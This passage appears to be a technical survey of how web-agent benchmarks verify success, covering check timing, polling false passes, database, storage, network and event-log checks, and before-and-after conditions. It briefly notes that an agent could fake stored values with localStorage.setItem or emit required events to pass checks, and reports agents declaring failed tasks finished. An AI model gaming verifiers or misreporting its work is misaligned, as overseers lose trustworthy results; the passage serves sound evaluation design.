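*StressWeb* (Bai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark of 149 tasks on ten purpose-built websites. After every action the agent takes, it records the DOM and runs scripts that check for milestones, such as reaching a page or completing a required field. A separate check of the final page determines whether the whole task succeeded. The agent can therefore get credit for a milestone even if it later goes wrong and fails the task.

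Checking after every action also makes the timing of each check depend on the agent's speed. A language model often takes several seconds to choose its next action, which gives the page time to update. If a faster model acts after half a second, the same script may read the page before the server has responded. Waiting for the page to settle before each reading would remove most of this difference.

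### Waiting for the page to settle

A fixed delay is too short for some pages and wastes time on others. Kim and colleagues instead wait for browser activity to stop. After each action, their program pauses briefly, then watches network requests and changes to elements, attributes and text. It treats the page as settled when no tracked request is pending and the DOM hasn't changed for 400 milliseconds. Chundru's automation program also monitors DOM changes and network activity instead of using fixed delays.

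In an example from *ProgramDistill*, the user has typed "Ship v2 release" as the title of a card on a project board and submitted it.

| What the program reads | Immediately | After the page settles |
|---|---|---|
| Status of the save request | No response yet | 200 (success) |
| Contents of the title box | Ship v2 release | Empty |
| Title displayed on the board | None | Ship v2 release |

A form check would pass this run if it read the page immediately and fail it if it read the page after it settled, while a text check would do the opposite.

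The settling rule has a limit of 10 seconds because some pages never become quiet. An animation that changes an attribute every 300 milliseconds never leaves a 400-millisecond gap. A chat application may keep a request open while it waits for new messages, so the verifier needs to leave that request out of its count.

Kim and colleagues exclude a recording if the page doesn't settle in time. That works for choosing test recordings, but a verifier that scores agents should count such a run as an error instead of dropping it.

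A page can stop changing before its work is finished. Suppose a site saves a form automatically two seconds after the last keystroke. For most of those two seconds, the page sends no requests and doesn't change, so the verifier may treat it as settled before the save begins. A server can also accept a request immediately and do the work later. The author has to know about such delays and allow for them.

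Pages that display dates can change from one day to the next even if nobody uses them. A booking form, for example, might offer different days tomorrow. Kim and colleagues handle this by setting the server, database and browser clocks back to the time of the recording. The clocks then run at normal speed, so delays and timeouts still work. Freezing the clocks would keep the dates the same but could stop an automatic save from starting.

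These measures don't make every recording repeatable. Of the 2,350 browser recordings that Kim and colleagues collected, 1,975 (84%) passed all their replay checks. Timing is only one possible reason the rest failed.

### The address example, moment by moment

Suppose the shop shows a new address before the server accepts it, to make the page feel faster, and the agent presses Save without entering a postcode.

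| Time after Save | What happens | Default card |
|---|---|---|
| 0 s | The browser sends the new address to the server | 8 Oak Road |
| 0.1 s | The page displays the new address without waiting | 12 Elm Street |
| 0.5 s | The verifier makes its first read | 12 Elm Street |
| 1.2 s | The server refuses the address and the page reverts | 8 Oak Road |
| 5 s | The polling window ends | 8 Oak Road |

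The success condition is that the default card shows 12 Elm Street. The continuous rule requires this for 2 seconds.

| Rule | What it finds | Verdict | Correct verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate read | 12 Elm Street at 0.5 s | Pass | Fail |
| Any time | 12 Elm Street at 0.5 s | Pass | Fail |
| At the end | 8 Oak Road at 5 s | Fail | Fail |
| Continuous | 12 Elm Street for only 0.7 s | Fail | Fail |

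The continuous rule correctly fails the run only because its required period is long enough. With a half-second period, it would have passed the run.

Now suppose the agent includes the postcode, and the server accepts the address at 3.4 seconds. Until then, this version of the shop displays "Saving…" and doesn't change the card.

| Rule | What it finds | Verdict | Correct verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
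| Immediate read | 8 Oak Road at 0.5 s | Fail | Pass |
| Any time | 12 Elm Street from 3.4 s | Pass | Pass |
| At the end | 12 Elm Street at 5 s | Pass | Pass |
| Continuous | 12 Elm Street for only 1.6 s before the window ends | Fail | Pass |

Extending the window to 10 seconds would correct the continuous rule's verdict. The immediate read is wrong in both cases.

Only the end rule gets both cases right, but it depends on the server responding within 5 seconds. If the first version of the shop showed the new address at 0.1 seconds and the server rejected it at 6 seconds, all four rules would pass the run, because the page would show 12 Elm Street throughout the window.

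The settling rule from *ProgramDistill* would handle all three cases if it tracks the save request. It would wait for the server to respond and then for 400 milliseconds without changes, so it would read the card at about 1.6, 3.8 and 6.4 seconds respectively. The end rule works much better when it depends on the page's activity and not just the clock.

### Why more polling can mean more false passes

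Under the any-time rule, every read gives a failed run another chance to pass. Let *q* be the probability that a single read of a failed run meets the condition by accident, perhaps because the page is halfway through a redraw. If the verifier makes *n* reads and they are independent, the probability of a false pass is:

*P* = 1 − (1 − *q*)<sup>*n*</sup>

With *q* = 1%, one read gives a 1% chance of a false pass. The eight reads in Playwright's 5-second schedule raise it to 7.7%. Fifty reads, one every 0.2 seconds for 10 seconds, raise it to 39%. These figures assume that reads are independent, but two reads 0.1 seconds apart will usually find the same page. The true probability lies somewhere between *q* and *nq*. Under the end rule, only the last read counts, so the number of earlier reads makes no difference.

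The same arithmetic applies to checks after every action, so agents that take more actions are more likely to get credit by mistake. In the normal version of *StressWeb*, GPT-5.2 averaged 66 actions per task and people averaged 7. If a script counted a milestone as reached the first time its condition held, and *q* were 1% for each independent read, an agent that took 66 actions without reaching the milestone would have a 48% chance of getting credit for it, compared with 7% for a person who took 7 actions.

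#### Checks that something is absent

Checks for absence are especially prone to passing too early, because a page that is still loading is missing most of its content. Suppose the user asks the agent to delete 8 Oak Road. The verifier opens the address book and waits until the page doesn't contain "8 Oak Road". The cards haven't loaded at the first read, so the verifier passes the run, even though the address could appear 0.2 seconds later.

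Playwright lets authors reverse a retrying check by adding `.not`, as in `not.toContainText`. The reversed check also stops as soon as it succeeds. It tests whether the text was absent at some moment, when the author probably wanted to know whether it stayed absent:

- Absent at some moment: there is a *t* for which the text isn't on the page.
- Absent throughout: for every *t* in the window, the text isn't on the page.

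Requiring the address to be absent throughout the window could fail a correct run, because the page may still show it for a moment after a successful deletion. As with the scammer's reviews in WebArena, the verifier should first confirm that the list has loaded. It can look for the heading "1 saved address" with one card below it and, in the same read, check that the deleted address is gone. The evidence of loading must be specific to the list, because the page's menu and title may appear long before the cards do.

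#### What a longer window can't fix

A longer window helps when the condition is right but the page is slow to update. If 1% of successful saves take more than 5 seconds to appear, a 5-second window will falsely reject about 1% of correct runs. An author can estimate this rate by saving test addresses a few hundred times while the server is as busy as it will be during the benchmark.

Under the any-time rule, a longer window can only turn fails into passes, so it can't remove a false pass. If the condition is that "12 Elm Street" appears in the address book, the verifier will pass an agent that saved the address without making it the default, however long the window is. If the condition requires the text "Address saved" but the page is in German, a longer window only delays the false rejection.

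Waiting also doesn't help if the save never started. In one version of *StressWeb*, clicks and text entries fail randomly 35% of the time. The agents' average rate of reaching milestones fell from about 54% to 46%. People still completed every task, but needed an average of 10.3 actions instead of 7. If the click on Save has no effect and the agent doesn't try again, the address won't change, and the verifier should fail the run.

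Long windows also slow down evaluation. A passing run can finish early under the any-time rule, but every failed run uses the whole window. With a 10-second window and checks run one after another, failures on 300 of WebArena's 812 tasks would add 50 minutes of waiting.

### Reloading before the check

Reloading the page removes an address that the shop displayed but the server hadn't accepted. When Kim and colleagues asked GPT-5.6 Sol to rebuild an application for tracking machine-learning experiments, the model produced a report editor that didn't save changes to the title and summary. The model's final checks covered the code's syntax but didn't include reopening an edited report, which would have exposed the fault.

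A reload also destroys evidence, some of which the verifier may need.

| On the page before the reload | After the reload |
|---|---|
| An address that the server refused | Gone |
| The message "Address saved" | Usually gone |
| Text that the agent typed but didn't save | Usually gone |
| A filter that the site keeps in the page's memory | Gone |
| A filter in the URL | Still there |
| An open menu or dialog | Closed |

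Reloading the page could destroy a correct result if the user asked the agent to fill in a form for them to review before submitting, or to leave a list filtered in a particular way. For these tasks, the verifier should read the page as the agent left it.

Some tasks require the page's state to survive a reload. In one *WebRISE* task, the agent writes a social media post, attaches an image and refreshes the page before publishing. The editor is supposed to restore the draft. One generated page lost both the text and the image, though its editor had worked normally until the refresh.

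The timing of the reload also matters. If the verifier reloads while the browser is still sending the new address, the browser may cancel the request, and the verifier would then fail the agent for a correct save that the reload interrupted. Reloading a page that came from a form submission can make the browser send the form again and create a second address.

Opening the address book in a new session avoids both problems, as long as the agent's original page stays open. It also leaves that page intact for other checks. But the verifier has to wait for the new page separately, since its cards may take time to load. The new page's elements are also different objects from those in the old page.

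To check the delivery address, the verifier can first wait up to 10 seconds for the agent's page to stop changing. It then opens the address book in a new session, waits for the list to load and stop changing, reads all the badges and streets in one call, and bases its verdict on that read.

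## Checks on stored data, network traffic and event logs

Even a well-timed check of the address book depends on details that the user never asked about, such as the class name on each card and the wording of the "Default" badge. Each card is a copy of a record on the shop's server. A verifier that reads the record directly needs no selectors and isn't affected when the page redraws. Another reason to avoid DOM checks, according to ServiceNow, is that they are closely tied to one browser-automation tool.

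A verifier can check data outside the page by querying the database or the site's API, comparing browser storage before and after the run, reading recorded network requests, or reading the application's event log.

### Database and API queries

Suppose the shop keeps its customers' addresses in a table called `addresses`. After the run, the verifier could send the database this query about customer 41:

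```
SELECT street FROM addresses
WHERE customer_id = 41 AND is_default = 1;
```

The check passes if the query returns exactly one row and its street is "12 Elm Street". The result doesn't depend on the page where the agent stopped, the language of the site, or whether the agent added a new address or edited the old one. The verifier has its own connection to the database, so it normally sees only committed changes. A draft in the form can't pass, and neither can an address that the page displays before the server accepts it.

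Whoever writes the check has to know how the shop uses its tables. The shop might record the default address as `default_address_id` in a table of customers and no longer update the `is_default` column. The query would then return 8 Oak Road after every correct run. Many applications also mark a record as deleted but leave it in the table. A check that a deleted address is gone from the table would then reject a correct run unless it also read that mark.

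An API query avoids some of these mistakes because the shop's own code interprets the tables. But the reply may come from a cache several seconds old, list only the first page of results, or leave out records that the verifier's account doesn't have permission to access.

Both kinds of query can run too early, because a server that queues its work may not have created the record yet. They also can't check anything the site doesn't store, such as a filtered list or a form that the user wants to review before submitting.

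The main practical limit is access to the site's data. Researchers can query WebArena's databases because they host the sites, but outsiders cannot query a real shop's database. *Safe and Scalable Web Agent Learning via Recreated Websites* (Chae, Park and Ritter, 2026) uses coding agents to build runnable copies of real websites, so that database checks can replace a model judge in training. A copy may still follow different rules from the original, for example by accepting an address without a postcode.

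### Differences in browser storage

*REAL* (Garg, Caples and colleagues, 2025) provides copies of 11 well-known websites, including Amazon, Gmail and Airbnb, and 112 tasks for them. The copies use `localStorage` as their database. This is a store in the browser that survives reloads and that all of a site's tabs share.

To submit a run to the leaderboard, the agent opens the `/submit` page, which captures the final storage and the agent's written answer. For a task that changes data, the verifier compares the initial storage, *s*<sub>0</sub>, with the final storage, *s*<sub>*T*</sub>. It tests the difference against a list of keys and required values, and the run passes only if every value matches exactly. A language model grades written answers to questions, and a run must pass both checks if the task combines a question with a change.

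In one of Garg and colleagues' examples, an agent had to add two products to a basket but clicked the wrong button for the second. It checked out with one product and finished as if it had bought both. A check that requires both products in the stored order would fail this run, whatever the agent reported.

Exact matches can also fail correct runs. The table shows how a copy of the address shop might store two correct outcomes.

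| Key | At the start | After adding a new address | After editing the old one |
|---|---|---|---|
| `addresses[0].street` | 8 Oak Road | 8 Oak Road | 12 Elm Street |
| `addresses[0].default` | true | false | true |
| `addresses[1].street` | None | 12 Elm Street | None |
| `addresses[1].default` | None | true | None |

If a task author adds a new address and uses the resulting change in stored data as the required values, the check will reject every agent that edits the old address. The check should instead find the default address and compare its street with the expected one.

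People completed 96.42% of the *REAL* tasks, with a 3-minute limit for each. If the same checks scored these human runs, they wrongly rejected at most 3.58% of them. The result doesn't measure false passes.

This method depends on the site keeping all its data in the browser. An ordinary online shop might use `localStorage` only for a login and half-finished forms, so searching it for "12 Elm Street" could find an unsaved draft. The verifier also has to read storage from the agent's own browser session, because a new session has separate storage.

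An agent can also write to the stored data that the verifier checks. Garg and colleagues let agents run any JavaScript on the page, so an agent could create the required values with a single call to `localStorage.setItem()` instead of using the shop's forms. An agent can't do this to a database on a separate server unless it has access to that server.

### WebArena-Verified's audit and structured response

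ServiceNow's researchers presented WebArena-Verified at a workshop in December 2025. They kept WebArena's websites but reviewed all 812 tasks, reference answers and evaluators by hand. According to the paper's abstract, they repaired checks that didn't fit their tasks, clarified ambiguous instructions and replaced substring matching with typed comparisons.

WebArena has groups of tasks made from one template, such as the same question about different months. WebArena-Verified also changes how scores are reported, by averaging the results within each template first, then across templates. If an agent passes all five tasks from one template and fails the only task from another, its score is 83% by task but 50% by template.

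Each run leaves two files: the agent's response and a recording of the browser's network traffic. The verifier needs only these files, so a developer who corrects a reference answer can rescore old runs without restarting the agents or the websites. Each result also includes separate checksums (short codes computed from a file's contents) for the verifier and the task data, so if a verdict changes, the developer can see whether either of them had changed.

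The agent has to respond with a JSON object that states the type of task (`RETRIEVE`, `MUTATE` or `NAVIGATE`), a status and any data it retrieved. The status is either `SUCCESS` or a specific error, such as `NOT_FOUND_ERROR`. In the original WebArena, agents answered "N/A" to impossible tasks, whatever the reason.

In ServiceNow's sample run of the task "Get the monthly count of successful orders 01/2023-05/2023", the agent gives 12 orders for "Jan", 7 for "Feb", 5 for "March", 9 for "April" and 5 for "May". For the typed comparison, the normaliser turns the months into full lowercase names and the counts into decimal numbers, so "Jan" and 12 become `january` and 12.0. All five entries then equal the reference. The result file keeps the original and normalised answers side by side, which makes mistakes in the normaliser easier to find.

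The monthly-orders task has no network check. An agent that guessed all five counts would pass, but that is very unlikely.

The task-type field prevents a false pass when an agent only opens the page containing the data it was supposed to retrieve. The agent reports `NAVIGATE`, but the verifier requires `RETRIEVE`, so the run fails. The status field covers the case where an agent runs out of steps and happens to be on the right page. That run fails unless the agent reports success.

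These fields check how the agent reports its work as well as the work itself, which can cause new false rejections. For example, a user might ask an agent to open their to-do list, and the agent might open it and also read out the items. The user has the right page, but the run fails if the agent reports `RETRIEVE`.

### How WebArena-Verified matches requests

The recording is a HAR file (HTTP Archive), a standard log of a browser's requests and the responses to them. As ServiceNow's *Utilities* explains, the evaluation ignores files such as images, fonts and stylesheets. Only pages, API requests and form submissions matter. ServiceNow's *NetworkEventEvaluator* describes the default procedure for matching them:

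1. Find the requests whose URL is the same as the reference and whose headers match any that the task specifies. The author can also match a prefix or a pattern.
2. Take the last request found. The author can choose to accept any of them instead.
3. Check the request method and the response status, which by default must be `GET` (a request to read something) and 200.
4. Compare the query parameters and submitted form data, if the task lists any, after normalising typed values such as dates.

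In a sales report example, the verifier looks for a request with a start date of 02/01/2023 and an end date of 02/28/2023. It can therefore reject an agent that opened the report for the wrong month, and it doesn't have to find the dates on the page.

ServiceNow's documentation describes the second step in two ways. In the procedure above, the check uses the last request that matches the URL, but the guide to network checks describes testing the last page the agent opened. An agent that opens its to-do list and then goes to the home page would pass under the first description and fail under the second.

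A check can also require a particular `Referer` header, which gives the address of the page a request came from. In a sample from ServiceNow's *Evaluation Results*, the request for a store's orders page must come from the dashboard. An agent that goes straight to the URL reaches the same page, but the browser normally sends no `Referer` header, so the check fails. This is a form of path matching and can likewise reject a valid route.

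A run scores 1 only if every evaluator passes. In a sample result in the documentation, the agent's response was correct but the recording had no request for the orders page, so the run scored 0. A response that isn't valid JSON produces an error, which also scores 0 but appears separately in the summary.

### Whether a successful response proves that data was stored

In their paper's abstract, ServiceNow's researchers write that they "verify backend state" for tasks that change data. According to *v1.0.0*, ServiceNow's guide to the new task format, the format replaces WebArena's page checks with network checks for changes that persist. The verifier uses the request and the response to infer what the server stored, without querying the database.

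That inference can be wrong in several ways. The status codes below are common choices, but sites differ.

| What happens | Response to the save request | What the database holds |
|---|---|---|
| The postcode is missing, so the server returns the form with an error message | 200 | The old address |
| The server replies with `{"saved": false}` | 200 | The old address |
| The server redirects the browser after every attempt to save | 302 | The old or the new address |
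| The server accepts the change for later processing, which then fails | 202 | The old address |
| The server shortens a long street name | 200 | Part of the new street |
| The agent saves the address and then deletes it | 200 | No new address |

A successful response shows that the server handled the request, but doesn't prove that it stored the data. A HAR file can include the response body, where an error message would appear, but `NetworkEventEvaluator` has no setting for checking the body. Its settings cover the URL, method, status, headers, parameters and form data.

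How much a status code proves depends on the site. An author can submit one valid address and one without a postcode, then compare the responses. If the server returns 200 for the first and 422 (a code for data it can't process) for the second, the status helps separate saved addresses from refused ones. If it returns 200 for both, the verifier has to read the record itself or open the address book again.

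Request checks can also reject correct runs. The shop's checkout page might save addresses through a different URL from the account page, and an agent that uses the site's API outside the browser leaves nothing in the browser's recording. ServiceNow also lists things its traces can't validate, including page text, the interface's appearance and the state of the page's scripts.

### The reported improvement and the two Hard subsets

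ServiceNow reports that, for its baseline agent, WebArena-Verified "reduces false negatives by approximately 11%", where a false negative is a correct run that the evaluator rejects. The abstract doesn't give the rate before or after the changes, so the 11% could be a relative reduction or a fall of 11 percentage points. If the original evaluator wrongly rejected 20% of correct runs, the new rate would be 17.8% in the first case and 9% in the second. The figure covers only one agent, and the abstract gives no comparable figure for false passes.

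The paper and the software use different versions of WebArena-Verified Hard, a smaller test. The paper's abstract describes 137 tasks and an 83% reduction in evaluation cost, which matches the reduction in the number of tasks. The package page for version 1.2.3 of ServiceNow's software lists 258 tasks, a reduction of only 68%.

According to ServiceNow's *Hard Subset*, the researchers chose the 258 tasks by estimating each task's difficulty from eight agents' runs, then taking up to three hard tasks from each category, or two from the easy categories. They excluded tasks that used only the map site, because of contamination, but included all 48 multi-site tasks. Scores on the 137 tasks and the 258 aren't comparable, so anyone who reports a "Hard" score should also give the number of tasks.

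Studies that use the full benchmark don't always run all 812 tasks. *Web$hell* (2026), a study of how agents access the web, used 789 because its researchers couldn't download the Wikipedia data that the other 23 needed. Including those 23 could change a success rate by at most 2.8 percentage points. Researchers can score old runs from saved recordings, but they need working copies of the websites to test a new agent.

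### How WebPageBench checks events

*WebPageBench*, published in September 2026, gets its evidence from events that the application's own code sends to a log on the server. It uses six Russian-language sites built for the benchmark, which cover general shopping, books, groceries, train tickets, hotels and documents. The page sends an event when a user or an agent does something meaningful, such as adding a product to the basket. Each event has a name, such as `basket_add`, and parameters, such as the product's id and quantity.

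*WebPageBench* has 152 tasks with 521 conditions, about 3.4 per task. The conditions use 19 types of event. If the log contains the events *e*<sub>1</sub>, …, *e*<sub>*n*</sub>, an ordinary condition *c* holds when:

there is an *i* for which name(*e*<sub>*i*</sub>) = name(*c*) and the parameters of *e*<sub>*i*</sub> match those that *c* requires

A parameter may have to match exactly, fit a pattern or satisfy a comparison such as "at least 2". The author can also group alternatives so that any one of them is enough. The run passes only if every condition or group holds. For example, one task asks for an economy train ticket from Moscow to St Petersburg and has seven conditions:

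- a departure city
- an arrival city
- a date
- a train
- the economy tariff
- an addition to the basket
- a successful payment

An agent that chooses the wrong tariff meets six of the seven and scores 0.

For quantities, *WebPageBench* compares the required number with the last event for that product. Suppose a user asks for two cartons of milk, and the agent adds two and then a third. An ordinary condition would pass because the basket held two cartons at one point, but the quantity check fails the run because the last event gives 3. Authors can turn this rule off when they want to test an intermediate step.

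The last-quantity rule covers baskets, seats and numbers of guests, but not every choice an agent can reverse. In the train task, an agent could select economy, switch to business and pay, and the earlier economy event would still satisfy the only condition on the tariff. Adding the tariff to the payment event and checking it there would prevent this false pass.

#### Changing the controls without changing the check

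Of the 152 tasks, 65 are originals and 87 are variants that present an original task differently. Most variants change only one feature of the interface. For example, the hotel site can take the number of guests through a pop-up, plus and minus buttons, a drop-down list or a row of buttons. All four send the same event, so the same conditions work for each.

This depends on every version of a control sending the event correctly. If one version didn't send it, the verifier would fail a correct run and the error would count against the agent. The published scores don't separate originals from variants, so they don't show how much changing a control affects agents.

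Some tasks also require particular steps. A hotel search has conditions for choosing the city, the two dates and the number of guests, and for reaching the results. If the counter already showed two guests, an agent that correctly left it alone might not trigger the guest event. An agent that opened the results directly by URL could miss several events. These correct runs may fail, depending on when the site sends each event.

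#### Finished runs and confirmed runs

*WebPageBench* records whether the agent declared each task finished, separately from the verifier's verdict. It reports results for 24 combinations of a model and a harness, the software that connects the model to the browser. The table shows four of these results, converted from percentages to numbers of tasks.

| Model and harness | Declared finished | Passed | Finished but failed | Passed but not declared finished |
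|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-luna with OpenManus | 152 | 90 | 62 | 0 |
| GPT-5.6-luna with OpenHands | 97 | 95 | 5 | 3 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash with OpenHands | 70 | 87 | 1 | 18 |
| Fara-1.5-9B, using screenshots only | 87 | 97 | 12 | 22 |

The first row has the largest gap, where the agent declared every task finished but passed only 59%. With OpenHands, the same model's two rates are almost equal because the two kinds of disagreement partly cancel. The agent and the verifier disagreed on eight tasks, but their totals differ by only two.

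The harness strongly affects whether a run ends with a declaration of success. The 62 finished runs that failed are all the agent's mistakes only if the verifier judged every one correctly. Each result comes from a single run of the benchmark, so a repeat might give somewhat different numbers.

#### What the event log can't express

The conditions have no order, so they can't directly test whether an agent did one thing before another. Sometimes an event's parameters or the site's own steps make the wrong order impossible. For example, a shop might not allow payment with an empty basket, but it would probably let an agent add a product to its favourites before or after buying it.

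The sites send events to the server but keep the basket, favourites and login in the browser's storage, so a task can't ask an agent to start in one browser session and continue in another. The researchers acknowledge that an agent could produce the required events without understanding the task. They think specific values such as product ids and dates make this unlikely, but they haven't tested it with deliberate attacks.

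The biggest limit is that the verifier needs events from the site. Developers can add these events to their own application, but someone building a benchmark on live websites usually can't.

### The delivery address, checked four ways

Here are four possible checks for the delivery address. The storage check uses a copy of the shop that keeps its addresses in `localStorage`, while the other three use the ordinary shop with a server.

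| Check | Success condition |
|---|---|
| Database | The account has one default address, and its street is "12 Elm Street" |
| Storage | A second address has appeared, with "12 Elm Street" as its street and `default` set to true |
| Request | The last request to `/account/addresses/save` contains "12 Elm Street" and the default setting, and the response status is 200 |
| Event | The log contains an `address_saved` event with "12 Elm Street" and the default setting |

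Suppose the server returns 200 even when it rejects an address, but the page sends `address_saved` only after the server stores the address. The "Make Default" button uses a different URL and sends a different event. The checkout page has its own URL for saving addresses but sends the same `address_saved` event.

| What the agent does | Database | Storage | Request | Event | Correct verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
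| Adds 12 Elm Street as the default, then opens the home page | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Changes 8 Oak Road to 12 Elm Street and keeps it as the default | Pass | Fail | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Types 12 Elm Street but never presses Save | Fail | Fail | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Presses Save without a postcode, and the server refuses | Fail | Fail | Pass | Fail | Fail |
| Adds 12 Elm Street as the default, then makes 8 Oak Road the default again | Fail | Fail | Pass | Pass | Fail |
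| Adds 12 Elm Street as the default from the checkout page | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass | Pass |

The database check gets all six cases right because the user's request is about a stored record, and the query reads that record at the end. The storage check makes only one mistake, because it requires a second address. The event check wrongly passes the agent that changed the default back, because the earlier event is still in the log. Checking the last event that changed the default would fix this, if the "Make Default" event records the address.

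The request check gets three cases wrong. Adding the checkout URL would fix one. To fix the other two, the verifier has to read the address after the last change, from either the database or a newly opened address book.

The recorded request is still useful alongside a database check because it can show that the agent's browser sent the new address during the run. The database shows which address is the default at the end, but not whether the agent set it.

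## Writing the success condition: starting data, valid alternatives and unwanted changes

The database check on the delivery address gave the right result for six runs, but none of those runs damaged anything else in the account. If the customer has another saved address, 3 Mill Lane, and the agent deletes it while adding 12 Elm Street, the run still passes. The check reads the database accurately, but its success condition doesn't require the other saved addresses to remain unchanged.

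A verifier can also test for more than the task requires, as the storage check did when it rejected an agent for editing the 8 Oak Road address instead of adding a new one.

### Comparing the state before and after

A query on the final data can't show that 3 Mill Lane was there at the start, so the success condition has to compare the state before the run, *s*<sub>0</sub>, with the state after it, *s*<sub>*T*</sub>. Computer scientists specify programs in the same way. *Theory of Programs* (Meyer, 2015) defines a postcondition, which says what a program must achieve, as a relation between initial and final states. It is a relation rather than a function because several final states may be acceptable for the same initial state.

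For a web-agent task, the condition has three parts.

| Part | For the delivery address | What goes wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| What must change | The default address becomes 12 Elm Street | A run that achieves nothing passes |
| What may vary | Record ids, timestamps, and whether the agent adds an address or edits the old default | A correct run fails |
| What must stay the same | The other addresses, the orders and the payment cards | A run that damages them passes |

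*LegacyWorld* (2026), a benchmark of older business software, puts similar information in a "task contract", which gives the goal, the changes that the task allows or forbids, and the assumptions about the starting state.

Pysklo, Zhuravel and Watson (2026), in *Agent-Diff*, turn the three parts into a program. Their benchmark has 224 tasks on copies of Slack, Box, Linear and Google Calendar. The verifier copies the database tables before and after each run and lists every row that the run added, deleted or changed. The author writes assertions about the changes the task requires and lists fields to ignore, such as `updated_at`. If *D* is the set of changes, a run passes when:

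- every required assertion holds for *D*, and
- every change in *D* either matches an assertion or affects only ignored fields.

### The condition for the delivery address

Let *A*(*s*) be the set of addresses in the account in state *s*, and let *d*(*s*) be the default one. Two addresses count as the same if their street, city and postcode match, whatever their ids. Assuming the account has exactly one default address before and after the run, the success condition is:

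- street(*d*(*s*<sub>*T*</sub>)) = "12 Elm Street", so the default is right;
- *A*(*s*<sub>0</sub>) \ {*d*(*s*<sub>0</sub>)} ⊆ *A*(*s*<sub>*T*</sub>), so every address that wasn't the default at the start is still there;
- *A*(*s*<sub>*T*</sub>) ⊆ *A*(*s*<sub>0</sub>) ∪ {*d*(*s*<sub>*T*</sub>)}, so the agent has added nothing except the new default;
- no address appears twice, and the rest of the shop's data is the same apart from details such as timestamps.

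The table compares this before-and-after condition with the earlier query, which reads only the final default address. The before-and-after condition gives the correct verdict in every case.

| Default at the start | What the agent does | Final query | Before-and-after condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 Oak Road | Adds 12 Elm Street as the default | Pass | Pass |
| 8 Oak Road | Changes 8 Oak Road to 12 Elm Street | Pass | Pass |
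| 8 Oak Road | Adds 12 Elm Street as the default and deletes 3 Mill Lane | Pass | Fail |
| 8 Oak Road | Changes 3 Mill Lane to 12 Elm Street and makes it the default | Pass | Fail |
| 12 Elm Street | Leaves the account alone | Pass | Pass |
| 12 Elm Street | Adds a second copy of 12 Elm Street as the default | Pass | Fail |

The condition allows the agent to remove 8 Oak Road. Changing that address to 12 Elm Street leaves the same list as deleting it and adding 12 Elm Street, so it would be odd to pass only one of them. If a user would want to keep 8 Oak Road, the instruction should say so, and the author should require *A*(*s*<sub>0</sub>) ⊆ *A*(*s*<sub>*T*</sub>).

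If 12 Elm Street is already the default address, the agent is right to leave the account unchanged, and a check that requires the default to change would wrongly fail it. But this starting state makes a poor test, because an agent that never opens the website also passes. *Davinci-Tool* (2026), a method for creating training tasks, avoids this problem by testing each target on the starting data and revising any that already holds.

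The instructions for the model judge in *OS-Themis* (2026) allow such a run to count as complete if the agent explicitly recognises that no work is needed. A deterministic verifier could do the same by requiring the agent to report a status such as "already set".

### When the starting data changes

A condition can also be wrong because its author copied a value from the starting data. *AgentProofBench* (Ning, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests for this mistake by changing the data while keeping the instruction and the verifier fixed. The benchmark has 97 tasks in 79 families and uses the four services from Agent-Diff. Its experiments date from October 2026. Agents and verifiers use the services' APIs rather than web pages.

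AI models write the verifiers, which are programs that receive the task instruction and can read the data from before and after a run. The model has to write each verifier so that it also works with other starting data.

The main experiment uses one task from each of 48 families, with three versions of the starting data.

| Version | Starting data |
|---|---|
| Source | The data the model could read while writing the program |
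| Background | The source data with changes unrelated to the task |
| Related | The source data with a change to a person, value or collection that the task depends on |

The researchers prepared one or two valid outcomes and two failed ones for each version, 558 outcomes in total. They also replayed a decision that was correct for the source data on the related data, where it was wrong. A program with the old answer hard-coded would accept this replay.

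DeepSeek Flash and DeepSeek V4 Pro, both with thinking mode off, each wrote 96 programs from the source data, two per task. The table counts the programs that made no errors.

| Test | Flash, out of 96 | Pro, out of 96 |
|---|---|---|
| Source outcomes | 89 | 83 |
| Related outcomes | 83 | 81 |
| Related outcomes and the replay | 82 | 79 |
| Same tests, but with programs written from the related data | 82 | 86 |

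The background changes didn't affect any verdicts. Six Flash programs and three Pro programs that were correct on the source outcomes made an error on the related ones, while one Pro program improved. More of the faulty programs, 7 from Flash and 13 from Pro, already had errors on the source outcomes.

Average accuracy, weighting valid and failed outcomes equally, was higher with new programs written for the related data: 94.8% versus 93.2% for Flash, and 95.3% versus 90.4% for Pro. The 95% confidence intervals for both differences include zero, though Pro's barely does, so the experiment doesn't establish that rewriting helps.

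These counts depend on Ning and colleagues' own reference verdicts. GPT-6 Astra reviewed 195 outcomes without seeing those verdicts. It reached a decision on 192 and agreed with the reference on 191 of those.

#### Active or Dormant

One task asks the agent to update several garden plots in Linear, a project-management service. For the plot "B3 - Herbs", the agent must change the assignee to Rashida and keep the initial status, which is "Active" in the source data but "Dormant" in the related data.

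One of Pro's two programs had the word "Active" written into its code. It required:

status(*s*<sub>*T*</sub>) = "Active"

The instruction requires:

status(*s*<sub>*T*</sub>) = status(*s*<sub>0</sub>)

The table shows the results for the status alone, assuming that the rest of the task is correct.

| Status at the start | Status at the end | Remembered "Active" | Comparison with the start |
|---|---|---|---|
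| Active | Active | Pass | Pass |
| Active | Dormant | Fail | Fail |
| Dormant | Dormant | Fail (wrong) | Pass |
| Dormant | Active | Pass (wrong) | Fail |

If the plot starts as Active, the two conditions always agree, so testing with the source data would never reveal the mistake. Pro's other program read the initial status each time and judged every outcome correctly.

The same thing happened in another task, where both Flash programs stored the user id of someone called Elena. When the name belonged to a different user in the related data, they rejected both valid outcomes. A program should store the description from the instruction and look up the matching person in *s*<sub>0</sub>. In the shop, it should look up the address that was the default at the start instead of searching for "8 Oak Road".

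Reading the current data doesn't help if the program interprets it wrongly. In a Box task, a Pro program had to find every JSON file of a certain kind. It opened the right file but didn't look inside that file's `results` list, so it found only eight of the nine qualifying files. The program still judged all twelve ordinary outcomes correctly, and only the replay, which left out the ninth file, exposed the fault.

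### How a false rejection can damage finished work

In a second experiment, Ning and colleagues used the verdicts to control agents as they worked. They chose 22 tasks and had one Flash agent and one Pro agent attempt each, always with the related data. They saved two states from each of the 44 runs, one when the agent stopped on its own and an earlier one just after it first tried to change something.

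They then assigned each run a program that Pro had written from the source data. If the program accepted the current state, the system delivered the result. Otherwise, the agent received a message to continue because the check had not accepted the outcome, with no explanation of what was wrong. The agent got at most two more attempts, after which the system withheld any result that still hadn't passed.

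The table groups the 44 program assignments by how well each program did on the prepared outcomes for the related data.

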